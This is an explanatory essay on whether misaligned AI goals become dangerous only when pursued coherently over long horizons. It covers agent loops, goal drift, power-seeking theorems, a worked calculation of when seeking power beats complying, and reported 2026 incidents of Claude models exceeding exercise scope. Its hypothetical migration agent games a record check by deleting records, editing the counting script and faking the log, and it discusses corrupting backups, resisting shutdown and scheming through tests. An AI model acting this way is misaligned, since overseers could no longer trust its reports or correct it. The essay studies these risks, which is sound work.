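# Coherent long-horizon goal pursuit as the point where misaligned AI goals become dangerous

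## What does it mean for an AI to pursue a goal over a long horizon?

Long-horizon goal pursuit is an AI system's ability to work towards one outcome through a long series of actions, adjusting to what happens and correcting its own mistakes. Companies want this ability in their products because most paid work requires it. An engineer writing a program or an accountant closing the books takes hundreds of small steps, and the later steps depend on the earlier ones. AI safety researchers study it because training can give a system goals that its makers did not intend, and one argument holds that such goals do little damage until the system can pursue them steadily over many actions. The argument depends on what "goal", "horizon" and "coherence" mean, and writers on the subject use the last two in at least three senses each.

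### How an agent works

Most of the systems discussed here are agents built on large language models. On its own, a language model takes in text, produces one response, and stops. Developers turn it into an agent by giving it tools, such as a command line or a web browser, and calling it repeatedly. The software developer Simon Willison defines an agent as something that runs tools in a loop to achieve a goal.

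*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the cycle in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The software around the model, often called the scaffold, assembles a prompt from general instructions, a list of tools and the user's request. The model replies with either a final message to the user or a request to use a tool. If the model requests a tool, the scaffold runs it, adds the result to the end of the prompt and calls the model again with the whole prompt. The cycle repeats until the model replies with a final message.

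Suppose a shop asks an agent to move its customer records from an old database to a new one, which will take two days because the copying is slow. The model first replies with a command that lists the tables in the old database. The scaffold runs the command and adds the list to the prompt, and the model replies with a command to copy the first table. Some hours in, the copying stops at a batch of 40,000 records because the old system stored dates in a different format. The scaffold adds the error message to the prompt too, the model replies with a short script that converts the dates, and the copying resumes. On the second day the agent counts the records on both sides, finds 212 missing, traces them to duplicate customer numbers and copies them again. Then it tells the shop that the job is done, and the loop ends.

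The goal carries over from one step to the next only through the text in the prompt and whatever tendencies training has put into the model. Every model has a context window, a limit on the number of tokens (word fragments) it can process at once, and an agent that makes hundreds of tool calls can fill it. Bolin explains that Codex replaces the conversation with a shorter version once it passes a set length. By the second day, the migration agent may be working from a condensed account of the first. If the shop asked at the outset that nobody touch the invoices, and the condensed account leaves that out, the agent carries out the later steps without that instruction.

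### Goals in the behavioural sense

Whether an AI system really wants anything is a hard question, but researchers can mostly study its long-horizon behaviour without answering it. Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, study what agents do and make no claim about what goes on inside them. They follow the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who held that treating a complex system as a rational agent with goals is worthwhile when it yields useful predictions. Grace (2021), in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, similarly defines a goal-directed system as one that consistently does whatever makes certain favoured outcomes more likely.

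The best test of what goal an agent is pursuing is how it responds to obstacles. Suppose the migration agent finds 212 records missing from the new database and deletes the same 212 from the old one so that the totals agree. That alone could be a mistake. But suppose the shop then locks the old database and the agent edits the script that counts the records, and when the shop locks the script, the agent types the expected total into the log. In the behavioural sense, the agent's goal is to pass the check, because an observer who assumes that goal will predict its next move well, while one who assumes the goal is a complete copy will keep getting it wrong. Agents can show a goal more or less strongly, and one that tries a single workaround and gives up shows it weakly.

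The passing check is also a simple case of a misaligned goal, an outcome that a system works towards but that its developers or users did not intend and would reject. It need not involve malice. Such a goal may arise because training favoured reward hacking, in which a model gets a high score in a way that defeats the purpose of the task. Or the agent may start with the right goal and drift from it. Arike and colleagues give the example of a coding agent that is allowed to change only certain files and does so at first, but gradually starts working in forbidden directories.

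Plenty of bad behaviour involves no misaligned goal. Sohl-Dickstein (2023) distinguished an AI that narrowly pursues the wrong goal from one whose actions serve no consistent goal, and noted that humans, apparently the smartest creatures on the planet, are often inconsistent too. An agent that corrupts the shop's records through unrelated slips can do as much harm as one that deletes them to pass a check. But the shop can fix a slip and expect it to stay fixed, whereas an agent with a goal looks for another way to reach it when someone intervenes.

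### Three things called "horizon"

A system's planning horizon is how far into the future it considers outcomes when deciding how to act. If the migration agent picks a layout because the shop's records will triple within five years, its planning horizon is measured in years. If nothing after the final count affects its choices, the horizon is two days at most.

The time horizon is a measure of task difficulty. METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems, introduced it in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025). It is the length of task that an AI completes at a stated success rate, usually 50% or 80%, with length measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. A task counts as long only if its parts depend on one another. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, a thousand separate one-hour mathematics problems count as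 a one-hour task done a thousand times, since a thousand people could divide them up. The typical long task is more like debugging a complex system, where each repair exposes new faults that only someone who knows what has already been tried would understand.

Another measure is the length of the run itself, in hours or steps, which is what people often picture when they hear that an AI has a "five-hour horizon". An agent may take twenty minutes to write a program that would take an engineer a full day. METR reports that agents are typically several times faster than humans on the tasks they complete, largely because they take fewer actions. They often write code in one go and have less to look up.

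In ordinary use, an AI agent can run for much less time than its measured time horizon. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examined how long the company's coding agent, Claude Code, works before it stops. The median stretch was about 45 seconds, and only one in a thousand lasted longer than about 42 minutes. At the time, METR put the 50% time horizon of Claude Opus 4.5, one of the models behind the product, at nearly five hours. These figures do not conflict, because METR measures tasks by how long they take people. Its tests also involve no human interaction, whereas in daily use the agent pauses to ask questions and people interrupt it.

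The length of a task doesn't determine how far ahead an AI must look. An agent that checks once a minute for a month whether a website is up takes some 43,000 steps, but a person could do each one in seconds, and none requires considering anything beyond the present minute. A model that answers a question about pensions in ten seconds may consider outcomes forty years away. A rising time horizon therefore doesn't by itself show that a system has goals for the distant future, and whether long tasks tend to produce such goals is disputed.

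### Three things called "coherence"

In the older, philosophical literature, coherence means having consistent preferences. Grace imagines an assistant program that buys its user a gym membership for $5 a week, upgrades to a $7 membership with added morning classes, and then accepts a $1 discount for going only in the evenings. The user ends up paying $6 a week for less than the original $5 membership offered. A program that values money, membership and better membership, but weighs them differently in each comparison, wastes its own resources. People disagree about how much follows from this, because almost any sequence of choices is consistent with some set of preferences, however odd.

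Coherence can also mean staying on one goal through a run. Arike and colleagues measured how far agents depart from their goal, which they call goal drift. They told agents managing a simulated investment portfolio to minimise the carbon emissions of the companies in it, then sent them news stories and emails that favoured profit. None of the messages directly told the agent to change its goal. Drift was the fall, compared with undisturbed runs, in the share of the budget going to stocks that suited the goal, so a drop from 80% to 60% counts as 0.2. With plain instructions, the four models scored between 0.25 and 0.37 on this task, and between 0.51 and 0.93 when the researchers swapped the goals so that agents had to pursue profit despite pressure to lower emissions. More emphatic instructions reduced the drift considerably. The scores are weak evidence about agents of late 2026 because the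 models date from 2024, but the method gives "staying on goal" a definite meaning.

A third usage concerns separate runs. If somebody starts the same agent on the same job thirty times, does it end up in the same place? Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, borrow a tool from statistics to answer this. They split a model's error into bias, the part that repeats from run to run, and variance, the part that changes:

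error = bias² + variance

The paper defines error-incoherence as variance divided by total error, which gives a number between 0 and 1. A model that picks the same wrong answer to a multiple-choice question every time scores 0, and the score gets closer to 1 as a model's answers scatter more. Most of the experiments drew at least thirty samples per question. The paper found that the longer models spent reasoning or acting, the larger the share of their error that came from variance.

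That result is easy to over-read because the measure is the share of a model's error that comes from variance, not the amount of error. *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case*, a critique from February 2026, describes a model with a variance of one in a thousand and a bias of one in a million, which the formula rates as almost perfectly "incoherent" even though the model hardly ever goes wrong. The objection is sound as a criticism of the term, and one of the "Hot Mess" researchers conceded in a reply that "cross-sample error-consistency" would have been a more exact name. The researcher added that the team had not studied whether the errors within a single transcript are consistent with one another.

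An agent can have either of these kinds of coherence without the other. One copy of the migration agent might spend its whole run trying to get round the count, while a second copy, started on the same job, does honest work and a third spends its run renaming columns. Each copy stays on its goal throughout its run, but the goal changes from one run to the next. Alternatively, every copy might lean towards deleting awkward records but drop the idea at the first locked file. The argument about danger depends mainly on the agent staying on a goal through a run and keeping it across runs. Consistent preferences matter less, except as a possible explanation of why a system would do either.

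### Error recovery

Both depend on error recovery, which means noticing a mistake during a run and repairing it before it ruins the result. Within a run, an agent that cannot recover from a wrong date format may fail on the first day of a two-day migration. Across runs, thirty copies of an agent will make different mistakes at different moments, and each mistake moves that copy a little further from the others. Hägele and colleagues observe that variance usually accumulates along a sequence of actions unless something actively corrects it. Copies that repair their mistakes can reach the same result even if they start differently and make different mistakes along the way.

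For questions with a fixed answer, a simpler alternative to correcting errors during a run is to ask many times and average the answers. When Hägele and colleagues did this with OpenAI's o4-mini, variance fell in proportion to the number of answers they combined. An agent acting on the world seldom has that option, because more attempts can't undo an action such as deleting a live database. It has to correct its errors during the run, which requires evidence of how it is doing. Anthropic's *Building effective agents* advises developers to make sure agents get "ground truth" from their surroundings at each step, such as the output of a command, and warns that errors can compound when agents work autonomously.

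Recovery may depend on simpler abilities. *Precursors, Proxies, and Predictive Models for Long-Horizon Tasks* suggests persistence, dexterity and adaptability. It reports that scores on a simple adaptability test, modelled on developmental psychology, had a 0.95 correlation with scores on SWE-bench, a benchmark in which agents fix bugs in real software. The result is preliminary, and the correlation may be high partly because better models do better on most tests.

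None of these abilities is tied to the goal the developers intended. What counts as a mistake depends on the goal, and the agent that edited the counting script after losing access to the old database was also recovering from a setback. Training that makes agents better at finishing legitimate tasks could therefore make them better at pursuing a misaligned goal, if they have one.

That possibility raises two questions. The first is whether misaligned goals are dangerous only when a system pursues them coherently, or whether they can also cause serious harm when it pursues them intermittently. The second is whether coherence develops gradually, so that people encounter weak versions of the problem before strong ones, or in jumps.

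## Why might a misaligned goal do little harm until it is pursued coherently?

The agent that typed the expected total into the shop's log had a misaligned goal, but the shop could repair the damage. Someone could notice that customers were missing, restore a backup and finish the migration by hand. To make the damage last, the agent would have to anticipate the restoration and prevent it. That might mean corrupting the backups, disguising what it had done, and keeping its access once people grew suspicious. Each step depends on the earlier ones having worked. If the agent abandoned the plan halfway, the damage would be only partly hidden, and the shop would have good reason to switch the agent off.

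An argument that runs through much of the writing on AI risk extends this reasoning from a shop's records to human control over AI systems in general:

1. Taking power from people who would object, and keeping it, requires many actions that depend on one another.
2. Power, resources and survival are worth that effort only to a system that cares about later outcomes.
3. A system that loses its thread, or cannot repair its mistakes, will not finish such a plan.
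4. So a misaligned goal becomes dangerous when the same system has both the motive to seek power and the staying power to get it.

"Dangerous" here means able to cause a loss of control that people cannot reverse. A misaligned AI could still do plenty of lesser damage before that point. The parts of the argument come from different writers, who attach different conditions to it.

### Motive and staying power

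The motive comes from instrumental convergence, a thesis the philosopher Nick Bostrom put forward in 2012. Things such as survival, money and better technology help with nearly any final goal, so agents with very different goals all have a reason to pursue them.

*Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2021) identifies three properties of the AI systems we should worry about. The first is advanced capability, which means outperforming the best humans at tasks that bring real power, such as hacking, scientific research or persuasion. The second is agentic planning, which means using a model of the world to make and carry out plans that serve the system's objectives. The third is strategic awareness, which means that this model is good enough to work out what would happen if the system had more computing power or tried to stop people from turning it off. AlphaGo, the Go-playing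 program, plans well but lacks strategic awareness because it models only the game. A language model that writes a good business plan on request doesn't meet the planning condition unless it writes the plan to promote some objective it has.

None of these conditions requires staying on one goal for a long time, and Carlsmith says explicitly that a planner's objectives need not be long-term or constant across circumstances. He addresses time when he discusses "myopic" systems, which have only short-term objectives. A planner with a long-term objective has more time to gain power and use it. It also has more reason to accept a disadvantage at first, for example by behaving well until the developers release it. A myopic planner has weaker reasons to seek power or accept such disadvantages, although Carlsmith warns that a very capable system could do a lot of harm in a short time.

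Ngo (2020), in *AGI safety from first principles*, comes closer to the argument's own terms. He breaks goal-directed agency into six traits:

- **Self-awareness:** the system understands that its behaviour affects the world.
- **Planning:** it considers many possible sequences of actions, including long ones.
- **Consequentialism:** it chooses between plans by the value of their outcomes.
- **Scale:** its choices respond to effects over large distances and long periods.
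- **Coherence:** it is unified behind the one plan it judges best.
- **Flexibility:** it adapts the plan when circumstances change.

A system may have much of one trait and little of another. Ngo holds that instrumental convergence leads to dangerous behaviour only in agents whose final goals are large enough in scale to benefit from power, and which keep pursuing power even when that leads to extreme outcomes. The second premise therefore depends on scale, and the third on coherence and flexibility. Flexibility is close to what the previous section called error recovery. The AI safety researcher Nate Soares likewise argues in *Ability to solve long-horizon tasks correlates with wanting things* that an agent that switches to a different target at each new obstacle won't reliably reach the one it started with. Even a system with all six traits may be harmless if its goal is to remain subordinate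 to people.

*Regulating advanced artificial agents* (Cohen, Kolt and colleagues, 2024), an article in *Science* whose authors include Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, proposes that governments forbid developers to build sufficiently capable "long-term planning agents". Its main example is an agent trained by reinforcement learning, which adjusts a system towards whatever behaviour earns reward. If people can withhold the reward, an agent that plans far ahead, and much better than people do, has a strong incentive to remove them from the process.

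In an interview with the Center for AI Policy, Cohen described an agent that works in a sealed room with a person and values only the reward it collects during the current episode. To leave, the person presses a button that ends the episode and then opens the door. The agent may understand very well how its advice will change the outside world, but those changes cannot affect the reward it is working for. The design therefore removes the agent's incentive to influence the outside world without reducing its intelligence. Cohen concedes that the agent would be awkward to use in business because it cannot interact quickly with the outside economy.

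Cohen argues that nobody knows how to make a safe long-term planner, though he does not think every such planner would be harmful. He also argues that tests won't establish whether one is safe, since an agent that recognises a test has every reason to pass it. *Position* (2025) proposes a different criterion for regulation, the sequences of actions that an agent carries out autonomously. This is closer to measuring how long an agent can keep acting than to identifying its goals, so a regulator using only this criterion would catch different systems from one using only Cohen's.

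### What the power-seeking theorems prove

*Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) formalizes the motive to seek power using Markov decision processes, a standard model in which an agent moves between a finite number of states and collects a reward in each. A reward t steps away is multiplied by gᵗ, where g is a discount factor between 0 and 1. A reward ten steps away is therefore worth about a thousandth of the same reward now if g = 0.5, and about nine tenths if g = 0.99.

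The paper defines power as the ability to achieve a range of goals. To measure it, take many possible reward functions R, work out how well the agent could do under each one from a given state s onwards, and average the results:

POWER(s, g) = (1 − g)/g × average over R of [V\*(s, g) − R(s)]

V\* is the value of the best possible behaviour under R. Subtracting R(s) removes the reward for the agent's current state, and the fraction stops the total from growing without limit as g approaches 1. Suppose rewards are drawn at random between 0 and 1. An agent that has been shut down stays in one state forever, so its power is 1/2, the average of a single draw. An agent that can settle in either of two states will pick the one with the higher reward, so its power is 2/3, the average of the higher of two draws.

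In their main theorems, Turner and colleagues ask which action is best under "most" reward functions, using "most" in an unusual sense. They take any assignment of rewards to states, shuffle the rewards among the states in every possible way, and count how many of the shuffled versions favour each action. If one action leads to a region that contains a copy of everything the other action offers, at least as many versions favour it as favour the other. Shutdown is usually a single state with no exit, so fewer versions favour it. Turner and colleagues conclude that agents which maximise their average reward over unlimited time tend to avoid being shut down.

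That result is for g = 1, where only the long run matters. Some of the theorems hold at every value of g, but they need symmetries in the environment that the paper calls hard to satisfy. At g = 0, the agent chooses the next state with the highest reward. If each state's reward is drawn independently from the same distribution, the agent is then no more likely to take a path towards many options than a path towards few. For values just below 1, the paper conjectures, but does not prove, that optimal agents tend to accumulate resources at the expense of others.

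The theorems support the second premise but assume the ability that the third premise is about, because an optimal policy by definition never loses track of what it is doing. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) relaxes the assumption of optimality and shows similar tendencies in a wide range of decision procedures that can be pointed at different outcomes by changing a parameter. This widens the class of systems that might favour power, but such a system may still be unable to carry out a twenty-step plan to get it.

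### A worked example

Consider an agent with two choices. If it complies with its developers, it earns 1 per step for 10 steps, and then they stop it. If it seeks power, it earns nothing for 20 steps while it carries out its plan, then 1 per step for ever. Assuming the plan works, the discounted totals are:

Complying: 1 + g + … + g⁹ = (1 − g¹⁰)/(1 − g)

Seeking power: g²⁰ + g²¹ + … = g²⁰/(1 − g)

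Seeking power is better than complying when g²⁰ is greater than 1 − g¹⁰. If x = g¹⁰, this becomes x² + x > 1, which holds when x is above 0.618, which means g is above about 0.953. An agent less patient than that should comply even if the plan is certain to succeed.

At g = 0.99, complying is worth about 9.6 and a successful plan about 81.8. If a failed plan yields nothing, the plan needs at least a 9.6/81.8, or about 12%, chance of success to be worth as much as complying. If all 20 steps must succeed and each has the same independent chance of success, each step must be roughly 90% reliable.

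| Discount factor g | Value of complying | Value of a successful plan | Success chance needed | Reliability needed per step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 6.5 | 1.2 | never worthwhile | never worthwhile |
| 0.96 | 8.4 | 11.1 | 76% | 98.6% |
| 0.99 | 9.6 | 81.8 | 12% | 90% |
| 0.999 | 10.0 | 980 | 1% | 79% |

Caring about the future and being reliable are separate conditions, and an agent can meet one without the other. With g at 0.90, even a flawless agent complies because the payoff comes too late to be worth pursuing. With g at 0.99, an agent that gets each step right 80% of the time has a 1.2% chance of finishing, so it also complies if it judges its own abilities correctly. With g at 0.999, the same agent should try, although it will still fail about 99 times in 100. More patience makes an agent more likely to try but no more likely to succeed. A developer whose systems became patient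 before they became reliable might therefore see many failed attempts before any succeeded.

In this example, the agent has an incentive to pursue the plan because the developers will stop it after 10 steps if it complies. If it could comply and earn 1 per step forever, no value of g would make the plan worthwhile. If the developers stopped it after 100 steps instead, g would have to exceed about 0.986. The example also assumes that any mistake ruins the plan, but an agent that can correct its mistakes may succeed even if its individual steps are much less reliable. Measurements are needed to show how real agents' success rates fall as tasks get longer.

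### Harm that needs no long plan

The first premise is the easiest to challenge with examples. One command can delete a live database. A criminal who wants to attack a hospital's computers can supply the goal and persistence himself, and needs the model only for technical help. Carlsmith notes that even narrow systems could be very dangerous, such as one that can design a novel virus or one that controls automated weapons.

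Gaining power may also take fewer steps than the premise suggests. Carlsmith observes that most people never try to build a billion-dollar company, but most would cross the street to pick up a cheque for a billion dollars. How long a plan must be depends on how capable the system is and how well people guard what it is after. Ngo points out that people might hand power to AI systems that never sought it. He adds that humanity conquered the world without anyone having to plan over centuries. Many individuals each extended their influence a little, by inventing a slightly better tool or exploring slightly further.

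Incidents in 2026 showed that AI agents can affect outsiders without months of scheming. In one, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests models, gave Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 a hacking exercise to retrieve protected data from a simulated network. The model had internet access, which was then standard in AISI's cyber tests, and ran without the safeguards Anthropic puts on its general releases. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model went beyond the scope of the exercise in nine of 43 runs, and its actions affected real people and organisations.

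Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four other cases, in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real outside systems. Their instructions said they were in a simulation with no internet connection, but a configuration error had put them on the open internet. The models were trying to complete bounded exercises, which was enough to lead them into those systems.

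Defenders of the argument reply that people can usually recover from harm of this kind. A crashed plane or a melted reactor may do terrible damage, but as Carlsmith says, nuclear contamination isn't trying to avoid being cleaned up. A system that does not seek power can do only as much harm as its existing power allows, and it won't fight to keep that power when people step in. The numbered argument needs this premise about recovery but leaves it out. The premise fits the 2026 cases fairly well. Anthropic told the parties affected by the four break-ins, and AISI no longer leaves internet access on by default.

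The argument doesn't fit every case. A pathogen keeps spreading even if the system that designed it has no further plans, and Carlsmith names pathogens and computer viruses as closer analogies to a power-seeking AI than a reactor is. A single launch of nuclear weapons would be hard to call recoverable. Repeated accidents also do harm even if each one can be cleaned up, and they would make up more of the total harm if failures really do grow less consistent on longer tasks, as Hägele and colleagues found. The argument holds up best as a claim about losing control to an AI system, since it is false that AI becomes dangerous only when it pursues a goal coherently.

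### From useful to pursued

Recent philosophical criticism focuses on whether agents would be motivated to seek power. In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, Thorstad (2026) distinguishes three claims that people often conflate. The weakest is that power would help agents achieve a wide range of goals. A stronger claim is that a wide range of intelligent agents would therefore pursue power. The argument for catastrophe requires the still stronger claim that they would pursue it far enough to disempower humanity permanently. Thorstad writes that money would help him with many of his goals, but he would not rob a bank tomorrow even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the rule of law.

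An agent's other values restrain it only if they outweigh what it stands to gain, and a longer horizon can increase that gain enormously. In the worked example, a successful plan is worth about 72 more than complying at g = 0.99. An agent that also subtracted 100 for the harm to people would comply, however reliable it was. At g = 0.999, the advantage grows to about 970, and the same penalty might no longer be enough to restrain it. Thorstad uses "rapid swamping" for the case in which attainable gains on some goal outweigh any concern about human disempowerment, and he asks why anyone should expect developers to build systems like that. Slight misalignment, such as placing a little too much value on people drinking green tea, would not be enough to cause it.

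Part of Thorstad's evidence is a conversation with GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024. He told it to imagine that it was a superintelligence whose only aim was to cure cancer as fast as possible, and asked whether it would consider giving everyone tumours to speed up research. The model answered no and gave sensible moral reasons. This is weak evidence, because a model's account of what it would do can differ from what it does. Carlsmith had already argued that capable systems will probably understand the goals we intend, and that the problem is getting them to pursue those goals. Claude Mythos 5 is far more capable than GPT-4o, and it still overstepped in about a fifth of AISI's runs. But overstepping in a hacking exercise is far less serious than disempowering humanity, and Thorstad is right that no known example of a misaligned goal comes close to that.

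His objections to the theorems are stronger. He replaces the single shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of states that the agent can enter but never leave, where it does only harmless things like counting sheep. By the method of Turner and colleagues, most reward functions now favour going to Dreamland. If real agents would behave that way, the danger has an easy fix. If they would instead treat all of Dreamland as much like being switched off, then we can learn little from counting states about whether agents will resist shutdown.

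Thorstad also doubts that we can learn much about trained systems by shuffling rewards. Most ways of shuffling a person's values would produce a criminal, but it doesn't follow that a well-raised person only narrowly avoided becoming one. Turner and colleagues partly anticipated this objection, noting that designers usually try to specify a good reward function and that some shuffled versions may be more likely than others. Their theorems describe what an agent with an arbitrary goal would favour, but not how likely training is to produce such a goal.

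The philosopher Dmitri Gallow, whose work Thorstad builds on, agrees that superintelligent agents may tend to keep their options open. But disempowering humanity could also close off options, for instance by leaving fewer agents to interact with. Gallow argues that showing that agents will seek power in any worrying sense requires more substantial assumptions about what they are like and what they want.

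These objections weaken the second premise but not the third. They mean that a long horizon is not enough to give a system a dangerous motive, since the content of its goal and the strength of its other values also matter. Carlsmith himself called this step one of his top candidates for where the argument's abstractions might mislead. The critics have shown that nobody has established that such a motive will arise by default, but not that it cannot arise. They also do not dispute that a system with the motive would need persistence to act on it.

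### The argument in Anthropic's risk reports

Anthropic has used a version of this reasoning in its safety assessments. Its risk report on Claude Opus 4.6 gives a "very low but not negligible" risk that the model's autonomous actions could contribute significantly to a later catastrophe. Anthropic's *Risk Report* of February 2026 includes a section headed "No dangerous coherent misaligned goals, limited context-dependent misalignment". Anthropic also said it did not believe that a later model, Claude Mythos Preview, had "dangerous coherent goals" that would raise the main risks it was considering, and it judged the model's ability to deceive too weak to invalidate the evidence. The word "coherent" limits these claims to harmful goals that the model pursues consistently, so they still allow for bad behaviour in particular situations.

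Anthropic's *Risk Report* of August 2026 argues that severe misalignment across all of a model's behaviour would very likely have been noticed, and that the expected harm from misalignment confined to certain contexts is low. It considers reversible and irreversible threats separately, which matters because the reply about recoverable accidents covers only the reversible ones. One limitation it lists is that dangerous capabilities and tendencies "might change suddenly with scale".

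Over the same period, Anthropic raised its estimate of catastrophic risk from misalignment from "very low" to "low". It made the change in the system card for Claude Fable 5.1, citing greater uncertainty after the cybersecurity incidents. Those incidents had no long plan behind them, but they made Anthropic less sure of its general picture of how its models behave. The company had not announced finding a coherent harmful goal. Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Opus 5.5, published in September 2026, kept the rating at "low" and referred to the August report for the reasons.

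Claude Mythos 5.2 followed in November. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) explains that both names refer to one underlying model and that Fable has extra safeguards against misuse. Help Net Security reported that month that Anthropic again rated the risk as low. Mowshowitz's review, *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026), describes the system card's alignment risk section as a "delta", meaning that it covers what has changed since the previous assessment. The case for Mythos 5.2 therefore relies heavily on an argument Anthropic first made about earlier models.

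It also rests on tests that the model often recognises. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that in 43% of the transcripts from Anthropic's automated behavioural audit of Mythos 5.2, readings from inside the model linked awareness of being tested to a specific choice it made, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5. As cheema points out, Anthropic says little about how that awareness changes the model's behaviour, or in which direction. Cohen raised this difficulty about testing long-term planners. A model with no consistent harmful goal would pass these audits, but so might a model that had one and knew when to hide it.

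## Does finishing long tasks mean having long-range goals of one's own?

Companies train agents to finish longer tasks because customers will pay for that. If the same training also gave agents lasting goals of their own, they would gain the motive and the ability to persist described in the argument above together, and a rising time horizon would be a warning sign of both. If it didn't, an agent could run a six-month project without caring about anything beyond it.

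### Wanting in the behavioural sense

Nate Soares thinks that being able to finish long tasks and having long-range goals of one's own go together. Long tasks require a system to return to the same target after each obstacle, and in *Ability to solve long-horizon tasks correlates with wanting things*, posted in November 2023, he treats doing so as a kind of wanting. This wanting is behavioural, like the goals defined earlier, and implies nothing about what the system feels. In an example Soares borrows from Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, nobody would say that a blender wants to blend apples, but people might if it spat out oranges, crawled to the pantry, filled itself with apples and plugged itself in.

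With wanting defined that way, the link to long tasks is almost true by definition, as Soares admits. His second claim, which matters more for safety, is that the outcome a system ends up wanting need not be the one its developers trained it towards. He says he gives even less argument for this claim than for the first. Evolution selected humans for leaving descendants, but humans came to want things like good food, warmth and the admiration of friends, and they later invented birth control. If AI training works similarly, a system that is excellent at getting round obstacles may treat the people trying to switch it off as another obstacle.

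Evidence for the first claim is fairly good. *Precursors, Proxies, and Predictive Models for Long-Horizon Tasks* reports that three simple tests besides the adaptability one had correlations above 0.8 with scores on SWE-bench, which fits the idea that long tasks draw on a general ability to cope with setbacks. But having that ability is different from having goals of one's own. Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, replied to Soares that language models already meet the behavioural definition, since they suggest ways around obstacles to whatever goal they are given.

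The migration agent is persistent, but its target comes from the shop. On Monday the shop asks it to copy the customer records, and it keeps going despite bad dates and a dropped connection. On Thursday the shop asks it to delete half of the same records, and it does that just as persistently. Christiano's point was that arguments about AI risk require a target that people cannot change by editing the prompt. He does expect more capable systems to want things, though task length plays no special part in his reasoning. He thinks a system that earns high reward in many settings is likely to want reward, or something that reliably went along with it in training.

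Soares had argued elsewhere that people can't avoid the problem by asking an AI for a complete plan and carrying it out themselves. Even chess has too many possible replies for anyone to write down every move in advance, so something has to keep reasoning as events unfold. Ryan Greenblatt, another safety researcher, answered that people could consult the system afresh at each step. Suppose a reviewer looks at each hour of an agent's work and rates how promising it seems for a goal six months away. Training on those ratings would push the agent towards work that looks good to the reviewer, and only the people would hold the six-month goal, much as a manager can pursue a long-term plan through employees who think only a few days ahead. Greenblatt conceded that this might be less efficient than training on final results.

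He also limited his reassurance to agents whose persistence comes from prompts and scaffolds that people wrote, and said it would no longer hold if reinforcement learning supplied most of their power. Daniel Kokotajlo, who broadly sided with Soares, expected the reassurance to weaken as systems got smarter and their written reasoning stopped reflecting their real thinking. Developers now routinely use reinforcement learning to make models that reason at length, so the 2023 reassurance applies less well to today's agents than it did to GPT-4. The goals this training produces still depend on what it rewards.

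One sceptic in the same discussion offered Soares's side a bet. He gave a 70% chance that by December 2025 AI could write novels that blinded judges would prefer to a random bookshop novel at least half the time. If AI could do this, he thought it 85% likely that a system as "tool-like" as GPT-4 could do it. The others objected that nobody had said how to tell a tool-like system from one that wants things. Soares's claim is still hard to test for this reason, because success at the task doesn't show which kind of system did it.

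### The kind of goal-directedness that sells

Grace (2022) objects in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* that the word "goal-directed" is ambiguous. It can mean utility maximisation, in which a system always does whatever best serves one fixed measure of value. Instrumental convergence applies most strongly to such a system. The word can also describe a system that pushes towards an outcome in many circumstances without taking every opportunity to bring it about. Grace calls this a pseudo-agent. Every real agent is one to some degree, because exact maximisation is too hard to compute.

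Grace describes a spectrum that starts with a thermostat. A better thermostat might also open and close the windows. At the far end, a system keeps your room at 68 degrees by upgrading the house, buying research and building a mining empire. Near the thermostat end, she imagines a household robot made of a huge number of rules such as "if in the hallway, move north". It could tidy a house reliably, but it wouldn't look for strange new ways to do so, and nothing in it would push it to become more consistent.

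Grace's economic argument is that buyers want AI that is goal-directed only up to a point. Goal-directed software is worth money because it saves someone the work of deciding what to do next. But if strong maximisers tend to cause damage whenever their goals are slightly off, buyers have a reason to choose software that is much less goal-directed. Employers often prefer staff who follow the rules to staff who advance the company in unforeseen ways. Grace expects the market to settle on somewhat more agency than is good for society, because some of the damage falls on outsiders, but she sees no reason to expect an extreme amount. For example, an AI running Walmart might forecast demand and plan against competitors without ever considering using nanotechnology to manipulate everybody's brains.

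Grace also doesn't think that inconsistent systems will necessarily become maximisers by correcting their own inconsistencies. For example, a system might prefer apples to bananas, rate bananas equal to oranges, prefer oranges to pears, and prefer pears to apples. If it tries to resolve a conflict between oranges and pears by valuing them equally, its preferences are still circular. Grace guesses that such failed repairs are less common than successful ones, but how fast a real system would become consistent, and how consistent it would have to be to cause a disaster, are empirical questions.

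The agents of 2026 don't much resemble the robot made of rules, because they find approaches that nobody planned. The Claude models in the break-ins described earlier did this to finish their exercises, which makes them closer to Grace's Walmart manager than to the thermostat with a mining empire. Her argument is weakest where the harm falls on people other than the buyer, because the buyer then has less reason to pay for restraint.

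### Goals that outlast the task

Carlsmith's *Scheming AIs* (2023) makes the question more precise by distinguishing goals that concern only the current training episode from beyond-episode goals, which concern what happens afterwards. An episode is one unit of reinforcement learning, such as a game or a coding job, and the system earns reward for what happens within it. A system with a beyond-episode goal may have a reason to scheme, which means performing well in training to gain power later.

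Suppose developers train the migration agent on two-day jobs and reward it when the final count matches. An agent whose only goal is a matching count has nothing to gain from what happens after the job ends. If its goal is instead to make shops everywhere depend on it, what happens afterward matters a great deal, and doing excellent work during the two days is a good way to pursue that goal. The two agents may produce identical work, so developers can't tell them apart by their scores on two-day jobs.

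Carlsmith distinguishes an episode in the everyday sense from the period over which training rewards the system for results. A developer might think of each conversation as an episode but reward a chatbot according to whether users return next month, and training would then favour attention to next month. He also describes two ways a system could acquire a goal that extends beyond the episode. The goal might develop on its own, for instance because training gives the system a goal with no time limit. Or training might favour such a goal because a system that schemes to gain power later gets high scores.

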